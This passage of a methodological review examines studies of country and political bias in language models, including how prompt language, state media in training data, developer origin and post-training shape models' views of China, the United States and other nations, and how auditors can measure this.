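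In another test in the follow-up, Choi and colleagues told models that a veto had blocked each of about 650 resolutions that were actually adopted, and asked which permanent member most likely cast it. Mistral named Russia 89% of the time. GPT-4o-mini named the United States 60% of the time, even though it had opposed too few drafts when acting as the American representative. Choi and colleagues count every answer as bias because nobody vetoed these resolutions, but the model has to name someone, so even an ideal forecaster would be counted as biased. It would be fairer to compare the answers with how often each country has vetoed similar drafts.

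### Advice on foreign policy

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) asks models what a country *should* do, so their answers cannot be checked against the record. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI collaborated on the project. Its 400 scenarios are divided equally among escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, Actor A has rejected a border treaty with Actor B and must either accept the border or send troops. Replacing the actors with real countries, such as China and Russia or the United States and Mexico, produced 66,473 questions for seven models.

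The models differed widely in how often they recommended force. When given two options, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so about 17% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B about 45%, according to the web page for CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force to the United States and the United Kingdom in more than half of those countries' scenarios, but no model did so for China, Russia or India. The models were also generally less likely to recommend that China and Russia intervene abroad. They recommended cooperation to each of the five countries over 75% of the time, but somewhat less often to China, Russia and India.

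Jensen and colleagues say their benchmark has no ground truth, so the gaps between countries are evidence of unequal treatment but don't show which countries are favored. Recommending force to the United States more often could reflect trust in its motives, knowledge of its military strength or an image of it as aggressive. An auditor could separate advice from expectation by also asking the model what each country would probably do, then checking the answers against that country's past disputes.

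The results changed little when the researchers kept only scenarios that all five countries shared. This check holds the situation constant, but the opponent may still differ, and using force against a weak neighbor is a different decision from using it against a nuclear power. A stricter comparison would give every country the same fictional opponent.

*Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), an updated version, adds DeepSeek V3 and again finds country-specific differences in every model. All eight models are old by late 2026. DeepSeek, Qwen2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* says DeepSeek shares this tendency with other Chinese models, and CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* uses it to argue that the United States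 and China should have common benchmarks. But Gemini and Llama are American, so the results don't show that the tendency to recommend escalation is distinctive to Chinese models.

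## The language of the prompt and the country of the developer

To separate the effect of the developer's country from that of the prompt's language, an auditor has to test models from both countries in both languages.

### Both countries' models in both languages

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, tested two American models (GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3) and two Chinese ones (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3). They chose 60 political issues from news coverage, 30 about China from American outlets and 30 about the United States from Chinese outlets. They put each issue into 100 everyday writing tasks, such as a letter to one's boss, with three framings and in two languages, which gave 36,000 prompts per model.

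Gemini 2.5 Flash then labeled each answer as only positive, mostly positive, neutral, mostly negative or only negative on the issue, or as a refusal. The score in the table below, calculated from the published results, is the percentage of positive answers minus the percentage of negative ones, averaged over the two models from each country.

| Developer's country | US issues, English prompt | US issues, Chinese prompt | China issues, English prompt | China issues, Chinese prompt |
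|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +7.4 | +13.5 | −25.0 | +1.4 |
| China | −5.7 | −14.9 | −16.2 | +25.7 |

On issues about China, switching from English to Chinese raised the score by 26 points for the American models and 42 for the Chinese ones. The Chinese models scored 9 points higher than the American ones in English and 24 points higher in Chinese. An auditor who tested each model only in its developer's language would have found a gap of 51 points and might have attributed all of it to the developers.

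The two influences also reinforce each other. If they simply added up, the gap would be 26 + 9 = 35 points, so about 15 points appear only when a Chinese model answers in Chinese.

On issues about the United States, prompting in Chinese made the American models 6 points more positive and the Chinese models 9 points more negative. Lim and Röttger conclude that Chinese prompts favor China and disfavor the United States, but in these totals they disfavor the United States only in the Chinese models.

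The levels of these scores mean less than the differences between them. The issues about China include cyber-espionage and the fentanyl trade, which few writers would present positively. The issues about the United States include panda diplomacy and a summit of China, Japan and South Korea, so a positive answer isn't always praise for the United States. Scores of −25 and +7 therefore don't show that American models are biased against China.

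To compare the two influences issue by issue, Lim and Röttger used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of label frequencies, *p* and *q*, are:

JSD = ½ Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ log(*q*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ), where *m*ᵢ = (*p*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ)/2

The measure is zero when the frequencies are identical. It averaged 0.066 between languages and 0.056 between countries of origin, so language mattered slightly more overall. It doesn't record the direction of a difference, so it can't show which country benefits.

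The language of the prompt mattered most for issues about China, such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance, the response to COVID-19 and the drive for technological self-reliance. The developer's country mattered more for some issues about the United States, including its influence in Latin America, its economic policy and its response to the Houthi attacks in the Red Sea.

The evidence about the prompt's language is stronger than the evidence about the developer's country. Each model answered in both languages, so the model is the same in both sets of answers. The comparison of countries rests on two models from each, and the models also differ in size, training text and post-training, so Lim and Röttger call their findings about origin descriptive.

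Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, draw a similar distinction between bias from a model's training and bias from the language of the question. They asked models factual questions and questions about political disputes in East Asia, in four languages. Answers to the factual questions tended to follow the language of the question, while answers about the disputes reflected both the language and the model's training.

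### How state media could change a model's answers

One possible reason for the language effect is that governments control much of what people write about them in some languages. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Nature*) investigates this in six studies.

**State text in training data.** Waight and colleagues compared about 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset made from web pages, with about 620,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Some of the articles came from newspapers and followed government scripts, and others came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. The researchers counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the articles.

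This was true of 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%. Among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of this text.

When the researchers searched for copies of state text and Chinese Wikipedia text in the same way, they found 12 times as many matches for state text. They also report a ratio of 41 to 1, but that is the ratio of copies of state text anywhere on the web to pages from the Chinese Wikipedia site alone.

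Companies rarely publish their training data, so the researchers looked for signs that commercial models had been trained on state text. They took 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of the state articles and gave each model the first ten words. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. This suggests that the models' training data included such text, but it can't show whether the text affected the opinions in their answers.

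To test for an effect, Waight and colleagues further trained three versions of Llama 2 13B, an open model whose original training data included very little Chinese. They trained one on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media, and a third on other Chinese web pages. The unscripted news matched the scripted news in topic, year and length. They then gave every version the same post-training in English.

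GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a version that had no extra training. If the training had no effect, each version's answers should be the more favorable ones about half the time. After training on only 6,400 scripted documents, the model gave the more favorable answer to almost 80% of the questions in Chinese. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favorable, but by less. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the version with no extra training answered that it was, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted documents answered that China is a democratic country.

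Of the six studies, only this one changes the training text, so it is the best evidence that state media can cause the bias. The matched news helps separate the effect of the scripts from that of Chinese news in general. Training on scripted news had much less effect on answers about other countries.

The size of the effect in commercial models is still unknown. The test model was trained on the scripted news last, and Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* cautions that recently added text has more influence. The effect was weaker when the researchers repeated the experiment with post-training in Chinese. A figure of 80% measures how often an answer was more favorable, not by how much.

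The researchers then asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's two answers to each question. The answers were translated into one language, so the assistants couldn't see which prompt had produced which. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favorable 75.3% of the time for 70 questions about China, and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for 191 questions about other countries.

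A larger test used 828 questions about six countries, with language models judging the answers. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favorable to China in 69% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 73% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude 3 Opus. In several models, Chinese prompts also produced more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea, but there was no clear pattern for the United States or the United Kingdom.

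The same difference appeared with 822 real user prompts from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and with 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All of these prompts and questions mentioned Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party. The researchers estimate that only about 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat concern Chinese politics.

In both tests, the same model receives the same question in two languages, so if the translations are equivalent, the switch to Chinese is what changes the answers. This doesn't establish that state media are responsible, since ordinary Chinese writers might also describe China more warmly than English-speaking writers do.

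If state control of the media affects models' answers, the pattern should extend beyond China. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, such as Vietnam, Poland and Turkmenistan, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. They asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in both English and the national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more favorable to its government the answers in the national language tended to be, compared with those in English.

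This result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. Their languages might have less varied training text, or their people might really support their leaders more. Two checks rule out some simpler explanations. The pattern mostly remained when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language. It generally disappeared when they asked about the United States and China instead of the language's home country, so prompting in these languages doesn't simply make every government look better.

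Together, the studies make a good case that state media contribute to the language effect. But the researchers demonstrated the full path from state text to friendlier answers only in small open models. For commercial models, they inferred it from memorized phrases and differences between languages. They also say they have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence language models in the past.

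### Newer models and the limits of a language gap

The models in the *Nature* paper are old by late 2026, so the researchers repeated several of the tests on newer ones. *Model Audit*, a page on their companion website, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All nine gave more favorable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions when the prompt was in Chinese.

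For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the answer to the Chinese prompt was more favorable only 59% of the time. The gap is small because the model's English answers are also strongly pro-China, not because the model is nearly neutral. In English, it described China's legal system as "fundamentally fair and just".

A language gap measures how much a model's answers change with the language of the prompt, not how biased they are. For example, a model that praised the Chinese government equally in every language would have no gap.

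*Cross-Model Audit*, another page on the site, addresses this by comparing different models' answers in the same language. It combines these comparisons with those between languages in a Bradley–Terry model, a method that also produces rankings of chess players. Each combination of a model and a language, *i*, gets a strength λᵢ, and the probability that its answer is more favorable than that of combination *j* is

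P(*i* over *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(λⱼ − λᵢ))

DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most pro-China model in both languages, with odds about 40 times those of an average model. Under this formula, its answer would be more favorable to China than an average model's in about 98% of comparisons.

Refusals make the newer results less certain. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the questions in at least one language and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%, often on the grounds that they shouldn't comment on foreign leaders. The researchers excluded every question that a model refused in either language. If a model mostly refuses the questions it would answer most one-sidedly, the remaining answers understate its bias. An auditor should therefore report refusals separately for each language and country.

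The researchers also repeated the study of 37 countries on newer models and found the same relationship with press freedom. According to *Cross-National Audit*, refusal rates ranged from 2.5% for GPT-5.5 to 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so DeepSeek's results cover a much more selective set of questions.

### Whether models favor their home countries

*Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025) found a more complicated pattern than a general preference for the developer's country, which a strongly pro-China model from a Chinese company might suggest. GPT-4o, Grok, Mistral and an earlier DeepSeek model rated six leaders on four policy areas, from 1 (very unfavorable) to 5 (very favorable). They also rated six countries and regions and the United Nations.

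All four models rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy positively overall, and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump negatively. DeepSeek was the only one to rate Xi Jinping positively, but it rated Macron higher than Xi, and among countries and regions it rated Taiwan and Japan highest. Mistral, which is French, did not rate Macron higher than the other models did.

Whether DeepSeek favors China thus depends on the comparison. It was more favorable to China than the other models were, but it did not put China above other countries. Chang and colleagues call the first comparison relative bias and the second absolute bias. An audit that reports only one could easily mislead readers.

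The researchers also tested DeepSeek and GPT-4o in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. Both models rated Xi and China more favorably in Chinese, and nearly all the differences between languages were statistically significant. But each model answered the same few questions many times, and enough repetition can make even a tiny difference significant. Significance here shows that a difference is stable for those questions, not that it is large or would appear with other questions. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (2026) similarly reports that models generally prefer democratic leaders but view authoritarian ones more favorably when prompted in Mandarin.

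Chang and colleagues then asked whether favoring a leader makes a model more likely to accept false claims about that leader. They told DeepSeek and GPT-4o to adopt an opinion of a leader on a scale from 1 to 5, and then to rate their agreement with flattering and damaging claims. One flattering claim was that Putin knelt before Xi in Moscow, and one damaging claim was that Xi was under house arrest after a coup.

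The models agreed more with flattering claims as the assigned opinion became more favorable. They mostly agreed less with damaging ones, but this effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, and in DeepSeek it was close to zero for claims about Xi and Macron. Chang and colleagues suggest that safeguards against attacks on individuals block damaging claims more reliably than flattering ones. If so, a test that uses only damaging falsehoods would miss much of the problem.

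The experiment shows that assigning a model an opinion changes which claims it accepts. But an assigned opinion is a kind of persona, so the model may only be predicting how an admirer would answer. To test whether a model's own leanings have the same effect, an auditor would need to measure its ratings of leaders without assigning an opinion, then check in separate conversations whether it accepts more false claims about the leaders it rates highest. The study also used only one flattering and one damaging claim per leader, so some of the differences between leaders may come from how plausible each claim sounds.

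### Translation and other confounds

Comparing answers across languages assumes that both versions of a prompt mean the same thing, which is hard to achieve. In Lim and Röttger's study, the Chinese wording differs in tone or meaning for two of the issues with especially large language effects. The Chinese phrase for "Xi Jinping's approach to governance" is closer to "Xi Jinping's way of governing the country" and has a classical, rather respectful tone. The Chinese phrase for "Chinese foreign influence campaigns" lacks the English phrase's suggestion of covert manipulation. The more positive wording may therefore explain some of the more positive answers in Chinese.

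Lim and Röttger translated the issues and templates by hand and checked that the templates had the same meaning, but a translation can preserve the meaning and still change the tone. An auditor could estimate how much this affects the answers by asking several translators to write each Chinese prompt independently. If switching between two Chinese versions changes the answers as much as switching from English to Chinese, the result is weak evidence that the language itself matters.

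Waight and colleagues translated the answers to hide the original language from the judges, but translated text can sound stiff, and a judge might prefer the untranslated answer. To offset this, they showed each pair to the language-model judges once in Chinese and once in English. For example, if the answer to the Chinese prompt would win 70% of comparisons without this preference, and the preference adds 10 percentage points to the untranslated answer's win rate, the answer to the Chinese prompt would win 80% of comparisons shown in Chinese and 60% of those shown in English. The average would still be 70%.

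Another way to limit the problem is to compare simplified and traditional Chinese. Mainland China uses the simplified script, while Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau mainly use the traditional one, and a sentence can have the same words in both. If a model's rating of Xi changes between scripts, mistranslation is unlikely to be the reason. Chang and colleagues found differences between the scripts, which suggests that their language effects don't come only from translation. But the comparison isn't a perfect control for state influence. In the experiment on Llama 2, training on scripted news in simplified Chinese also strongly affected answers in traditional Chinese, because the two scripts share many characters.

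Web search can also create a language effect without any difference in training. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested 11 chatbots on ten false pro-China claims in English and Mandarin. The chatbots did worse in Mandarin, which NewsGuard attributes to the sources and systems they rely on in each language. A chatbot that searches in Mandarin may find more state media, even if the underlying model has no preference. An auditor should turn search off, or test with and without it and report the difference.

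Finally, a model may treat the language as a clue about the user. Someone who writes in simplified Chinese probably grew up in mainland China, and the model may adjust its answer to suit that person. To test this, an auditor could add "I live in Beijing" to an English prompt and "I live in Chicago" to a Chinese one. If the answers vary more with the city than with the language, the model is adapting to who the user seems to be.

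### When prompt language doesn't help a country

Prompting a model in a country's language doesn't always improve that country's score. In the study by Salnikov and colleagues, Qwen favored American accounts of history more when prompted in Chinese than in English. Similarly, an auditor who uses a model's classifications of short texts to score countries might find that the scores favor the West, and that prompting in Chinese or Russian doesn't reduce this bias. Such results seem to contradict Waight and colleagues, but there are several ways both could be right.

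The studies may measure different things, because the prompt language can have a consistent effect on a model's ratings and still hardly change its overall preference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model rates the United States 70 and China 40 in English, and 70 and 45 in Chinese. In a paired comparison, the Chinese prompt would produce the more favorable view of China every time, but the model's preference for the United States would shrink only from 30 points to 25.

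The gap between two countries can also stay the same when a model becomes more favorable to both. In Lim and Röttger's study, the American models became more positive about issues concerning both countries when the prompts were in Chinese. An auditor who measures only the gap would miss any shared increase.

The type of task may also matter. A model asked to describe the Chinese government has to choose the facts, arguments and tone, and it may draw on different text in each language. When the task is to classify the tone of a short news item, the prompt already contains most of the necessary information, so the language has less to influence. This fits the earlier evidence that a country's name matters more when a text provides less information. The type of task could also help explain Qwen's choices, because the prompt included both accounts of each event.

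The difference between open and closed answers does not by itself explain the conflict, because Chang and colleagues used a closed scale from 1 to 5 and the ratings still changed with the language. Whether the prompt supplies the content to be judged may matter more. A request to rate Xi Jinping from 1 to 5 provides little more than a name, while a request to classify a paragraph about him also provides the evidence.

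No study described here tests this explanation directly, and the studies differ in their models, topics and translations. An auditor could test it by giving one model three tasks about the same subject, such as China's response to the pandemic, in both languages:

- write a paragraph about it
- rate it from 1 to 5 with no further information
- rate the tone of a prepared paragraph about it from 1 to 5

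Independent judges would score the written paragraphs on the same scale. If switching to Chinese raised the scores by 0.8 points for the first task, 0.6 for the second and 0.1 for the third, the amount of content in the prompt would explain most of the difference. If only the first task's scores changed, the open format would be a better explanation. The auditor should run the same tasks for the United States to see whether Chinese prompts favor China or just produce more positive answers.

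### Praise for one government and hostility to another

A model can praise the Chinese government without being hostile to the United States. Lim and Röttger's results make it possible to roughly separate praise from hostility.

| Share of answers | American models, English | American models, Chinese | Chinese models, English | Chinese models, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive on China issues | 12% | 27% | 14% | 39% |
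| Negative on China issues | 37% | 25% | 31% | 13% |
| Positive on US issues | 22% | 26% | 13% | 15% |
| Negative on US issues | 14% | 12% | 19% | 30% |

When the prompts were in Chinese, the American models became more positive about issues concerning China, but no more negative about those concerning the United States. The Chinese models became both more positive about Chinese issues and more negative about US ones. The study tested only two models from each country, so this pattern is worth testing further but shouldn't be treated as a general rule.

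Using their 828 questions, Waight and colleagues found DeepSeek-R1 more favorable than GPT-4o to China, Russia and North Korea, and less favorable to the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. DeepSeek's answers might be hostile to the three Western countries, or GPT-4o's might flatter them. A judge who only picks the more favorable answer can't tell which, so an auditor should also have each answer rated on its own.

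In *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini-high 1,200 questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and assessed the answers separately for Chinese state propaganda and anti-American sentiment. Tests of whether models repeat false claims need the same separation. Half of NewsGuard's ten claims target the West, so a single failure rate would not distinguish a model that repeats attacks on Western countries from one that only repeats praise for China.

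Nearly all of the questions in these studies concern governments, leaders, institutions or policies, so even a clear increase in criticism of the United States would not show hostility toward Americans. *StereoTales* found that stereotypes about groups of people vary with the prompt's language, but it has no results for individual nations. To measure bias against a rival people, an auditor could ask American and Chinese models, in both languages, to rate the American, Chinese and Brazilian governments and the honesty and warmth of ordinary people from each country. If only the ratings of governments changed with the language, the model would be repeating a political position. Much better evidence of outgroup bias would be a Chinese prompt that also lowered the ratings of ordinary Americans but not those of Brazilians.

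## Base models compared with post-trained models

Two studies from 2026 reach apparently opposite conclusions about when a model becomes biased between countries. Bladon and Bent found little preference in most base models and clear preferences after post-training. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, found bias in base models that became somewhat weaker after post-training. Which study is right determines whether a developer who wants to reduce national bias should change the base model's training text or the examples and preference judgments used in post-training.

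### A preference that appears after post-training

Bladon and Bent compared the base and post-trained versions of seven models, each from a different company. Their 79 scenarios cover 13 kinds of dispute, such as border clashes, espionage and trade pressure. They filled in each scenario with all 28 pairs of eight countries (China, the United States, Japan, France, Canada, Australia, Indonesia and Venezuela) and translated everything into French and Chinese.

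The first country named is the aggressor in some scenarios and the defender in others. The main analysis uses the 31 scenarios in which the preferred country flipped between two opposite questions (which country acted more justifiably, and which less justifiably) in at least 70% of the 42 model-language combinations. Lowering this cutoff to 50% increases the number of scenarios to 75 and doesn't change the direction of the effects.

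The scores below are log-odds in favor of China on English prompts, averaged over both orders of the options and all seven opponents. The base scores for the three Western models are approximate values derived from the published shifts. The last column comes from a separate check in which the post-trained models explained their reasoning before choosing.

| Model | Developed in | Base | Post-trained | Written choices for China |
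|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | China | −0.15 | +2.91 | 52% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | China | −0.25 | +0.17 | 44% |
| GLM 4 9B | China | −1.47 | −0.10 | 48% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | China | −0.47 | −0.72 | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | United States | −0.2 | −0.96 | 50% |
| Gemma 4 8B | United States | −0.3 | −1.01 | 29% |
| Mistral 7B | France | −0.7 | −2.77 | 25% |

Qwen's base score is not significantly different from zero, but its post-trained score corresponds to odds of about 18 to 1 in favor of China. The preference was similar for politically charged and routine disputes. Telling Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible reduced its score on the "more justifiably" question by only about half, from +3.09 to +1.37.

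Six of the seven models moved toward their developer's side, meaning toward China for Chinese companies and away from it for Western ones. If each direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 12.5% of the time (p = 0.125). A t-test, which also accounts for the size of each shift, gives p = 0.032. With only seven companies, this is suggestive evidence of a general pattern.

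One of the six, GLM, is also doubtful. Its base model had much larger national preferences than the other base models, and Bladon and Bent suspect that it had already been trained on some post-training data. They exclude it from their claim that base models are nearly neutral but keep it in the count of six out of seven. Without it, the count is five out of six (p = 0.22).

### What counts as the developer's side

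A model that shifts away from China does not necessarily shift toward its developer's own country. Post-trained Mistral, whose developer is French, scored −1.46 for France in English and +0.45 in French. The latter is the only positive score for France that the researchers highlight as a sign that a developer's language brings out a preference for its country. However, Mistral put only 9% of its probability on the two answer letters in English, compared with 60% in French, so the English score covers a much smaller share of its likely answers.

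The average over seven opponents also hides differences between them that matter for rivalry. Qwen favored China over Japan (+4.39) and the United States (+4.34) much more than over Venezuela (+1.11) or Indonesia (+0.78). Yi, the one model that moved against its developer's side, still favored China over the United States by 1.43, so an auditor who tested only that pair would have called it pro-China. Its negative average came from other opponents, such as Canada (−1.80).

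The experiment also used invented names to check whether the models' answers just reflected what real countries had done. Qwen scored highest for the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" (+0.88) and lowest for the English-sounding "Bretherland" (−1.03). Mistral showed the opposite pattern. A Chinese-sounding name seems to be enough to affect the answer, though perhaps only because the models associate it with the real China.

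### New preferences or more decisive answers

Post-training often makes a model more decisive, which could account for some of the shifts. Suppose a base model gives China a probability of 0.45 and the other country 0.55. If post-training changes these to 0.05 and 0.95, China's log-odds fall from −0.20 to −2.94, even though the model still favors the same country.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, measured this kind of change in Olmo-3-7B, whose developer has released a version from each stage of training. They asked each version 4,442 questions that have many acceptable answers (for example, "Choose a random popular butterfly"), 30 times each. The base model gave the same answer more than 65% of the time on 17.8% of the questions. That share rose to 35.8% after training on example answers, 46.2% after training on pairs of better and worse replies,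 and 51.5% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The questions were not specific to nations, but the results show that a model can become more fixed in its choices at every stage of post-training.

All seven base models in the table lean at least slightly against China. If post-training only made the models more decisive, every score would become more negative, and for the three Western companies that would count as a move toward the developer's side. Those companies' results are therefore weak evidence that post-training gave their models a new preference.

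Qwen is different because greater decisiveness can't explain its change from −0.15 to +2.91. Becoming more decisive multiplies the log-odds by a positive number, which can't change their sign. Even the top of the confidence interval for its base score, about +0.04, would have to grow more than seventyfold to reach +2.91. So either post-training changed Qwen's preference or the base model had one that the forced choice failed to detect. Bladon and Bent acknowledge the second possibility, although their paper's title says that the bias "originates in post-training".

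An auditor could test the decisiveness explanation using scores for all eight countries. If a base model ranks them in the same order as its post-trained version, post-training has probably amplified an existing preference. A different order would be evidence that post-training changed the preference itself.

### When the models explain themselves

The check with written explanations weakens the result for Qwen. Each post-trained model answered 60 times, writing one or two sentences of reasoning before it chose. Qwen chose China in about 31 of its 60 answers. It tended to choose whichever country was option B and to describe that country's action as more justified, whether or not the country was China.

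Bladon and Bent point out that the probabilities behind Qwen's letters still favored China, by +0.84, and that six of the seven models kept the same sign as in the forced choice. This is evidence of a remaining preference, but users read the answer, not the probabilities. With 60 answers, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so only Gemma and Mistral clearly favored one side in writing, both against China. Qwen's pro-China score, the strongest in the study, therefore hardly showed in its written answers.

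The researchers didn't run this check on base models, so it can't show whether post-training changed the written answers. Post-training could also affect written answers differently from the forced choice. GLM scored −0.10 when it had to answer at once and −2.47 after its own reasoning.

Even forced-choice scores depend on technical details. Yi's post-trained version often begins its answer with an opening parenthesis, as in "(A)". When the researchers did not account for this, Yi scored −0.22, which looked like a shift toward China. When they supplied the parenthesis and read the next token, it scored −0.72, a shift away from China. Auditors comparing base and post-trained models therefore have to check how each model starts its answers.

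### A bias that post-training seems to reduce

Elbouanani and colleagues had models classify sentences in which only the name changed, a task closer to analyzing news reports than to taking sides. The full audit covers politicians, companies and countries in English, Russian and Chinese, with 16 models and four prompt formats. It produced 1.9 billion data points, of which about 177 million concern 228 countries and territories.

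In the four tasks about countries, models rated the sentiment of a sentence, the credibility of an action, the urgency of a humanitarian crisis and the seriousness of a breach of international law. GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 sentences for each task. In one sentence, conditions "in areas governed by X deteriorated rapidly" after weeks of blocked aid. The researchers replaced X with the name of each country in turn.

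Each possible label has a weight, *w*, which is higher for more favorable labels. In the humanitarian task, the weights are 4 for low urgency, 3 for moderate, 2 for high and 1 for critical. The score for country *e* in sentence *t* is the average weight, using the model's probabilities:

*s*(*e*, *t*) = Σ *w*ₖ P(label *k* | *t*, *e*)

If a model gives Sudan a probability of 0.4 for high urgency and 0.6 for critical, Sudan's score is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4. If it gives Sweden the reverse, Sweden's score is 1.6. The researchers then subtract the mean for all countries in that sentence (μ) and divide by the standard deviation (σ):

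δ(*e*, *t*) = (*s*(*e*, *t*) − μₜ) / σₜ

A country's bias score for a task is the average of δ over all the sentences. Averaging the four tasks gives its overall score.

Switzerland and four Nordic countries (Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden) had the five highest overall scores, all between +0.56 and +0.62. North Korea had the lowest, at −1.26, and the Gaza Strip and Syria were both close to −1. Russia and Venezuela came next, at just below −0.5.

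Western industrialized countries averaged +0.277 and the Global South −0.053. The ranking depended on the task. Israel averaged +0.149 on three tasks but −0.427 on international law, where the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia and China also scored poorly. Models seem to associate powerful states with serious breaches whether or not those states are Western.

Elbouanani and colleagues argue that a country's reputation should be irrelevant because the sentence already determines the label. That is a reasonable use of the equal-treatment standard, but a low score isn't always harmful. The scoring counts "critical" urgency as unfavorable to a country, although that rating might lead an aid agency to send more help. The researchers also checked their artificial sentences against real text and found mostly strong correlations, but the real texts concerned politicians, parties, companies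 and news sources, so the method is less well tested for countries.

The average size of the bias was 0.432 in base models and 0.346 in post-trained ones, a drop of 20%. This drop seems to contradict Bladon and Bent, but it fits evidence from Hu and colleagues that tuned models express less hostility when completing unfinished sentences. The direction of the bias stayed the same, with richer countries scoring higher in both base and post-trained models.

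### Problems with the reported drop

The paper reports the same two numbers, 0.432 and 0.346, for the average size of the bias and, a few paragraphs earlier, for how much a model's bias varies between languages. Two different measures are very unlikely to give identical results, so one pair is probably a copying error. The error is more likely to be in the figures for size, because the paper's other averages for size range from about 0.07 to 0.22.

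The published effect size for the drop in bias is 0.086, which is negligible by the paper's own standard. This figure may be another mistake, because it exactly equals the difference between the two averages (0.432 − 0.346), and an effect size should be that difference divided by a standard deviation. The paper concludes that post-training reduces bias, but one sentence describes the bias in base models as "attenuated", or weaker.

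The comparison is also uneven because only four of the 16 models, two from Llama 3 and two from Qwen3, are base models. The 12 post-trained models include other families and sizes. Some of the published charts compare base and post-trained versions of the same model, and these support the claim better than the averages do. The base versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B show larger biases than their post-trained versions, and the researchers report the same for Llama-3-70B. Both versions of Llama-3-8B have political scores close to zero.

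Even if the averages are correct, the gaps between countries may not have shrunk. If three countries have raw scores of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 for one sentence, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1.22, 0 and +1.22. Raw scores of 1, 2 and 3 give the same result, though the gaps between them are ten times as large.

Because every sentence contributes the same total spread, the final scores depend on how well the sentences agree. If the standardized country scores for *n* sentences have an average correlation of *r* with each other, the variance of the final scores is

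1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*r*

With 1,000 sentences, this is almost equal to *r*. The final scores are large when the sentences all rank the countries the same way, and average out to nearly zero when the rankings are unrelated. For roughly normally distributed scores, an average absolute score of 0.432 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.29, and 0.346 to about 0.19. Post-training may have reduced the gaps that all the sentences share, or made the ranking vary more from sentence to sentence. The researchers could tell which happened by publishing the raw gaps, which they must already have.

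For most countries, classification accuracy (measured by F1) stayed close to the average, but for North Korea it was 0.10 lower overall and 0.16 lower on the credibility task. A country's name can therefore lead a model to choose the wrong label, though large effects seem limited to a few countries.

### How both results could hold

Elbouanani and colleagues' method would detect whether a base model had absorbed countries' reputations, such as those of Sweden and North Korea, from its training text. Bladon and Bent tested only whether a model favors one country over another in a dispute, such as one between China and Canada over airspace. A base model could have absorbed those reputations without favoring either side in such a dispute.

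An average over hundreds of countries can also hide a large change for one. Here is an invented example with four:

| | Sweden | Brazil | China | North Korea | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | +0.8 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 0.50 |
| Post-trained model | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.4 | −0.7 | 0.40 |

The average size of the bias falls by 20%, about the same as in the reported result. Sweden still scores well and North Korea badly, but China rises from slightly below average to level with Sweden. One study could correctly report that post-training reduced bias overall, and another that it created a preference for China.

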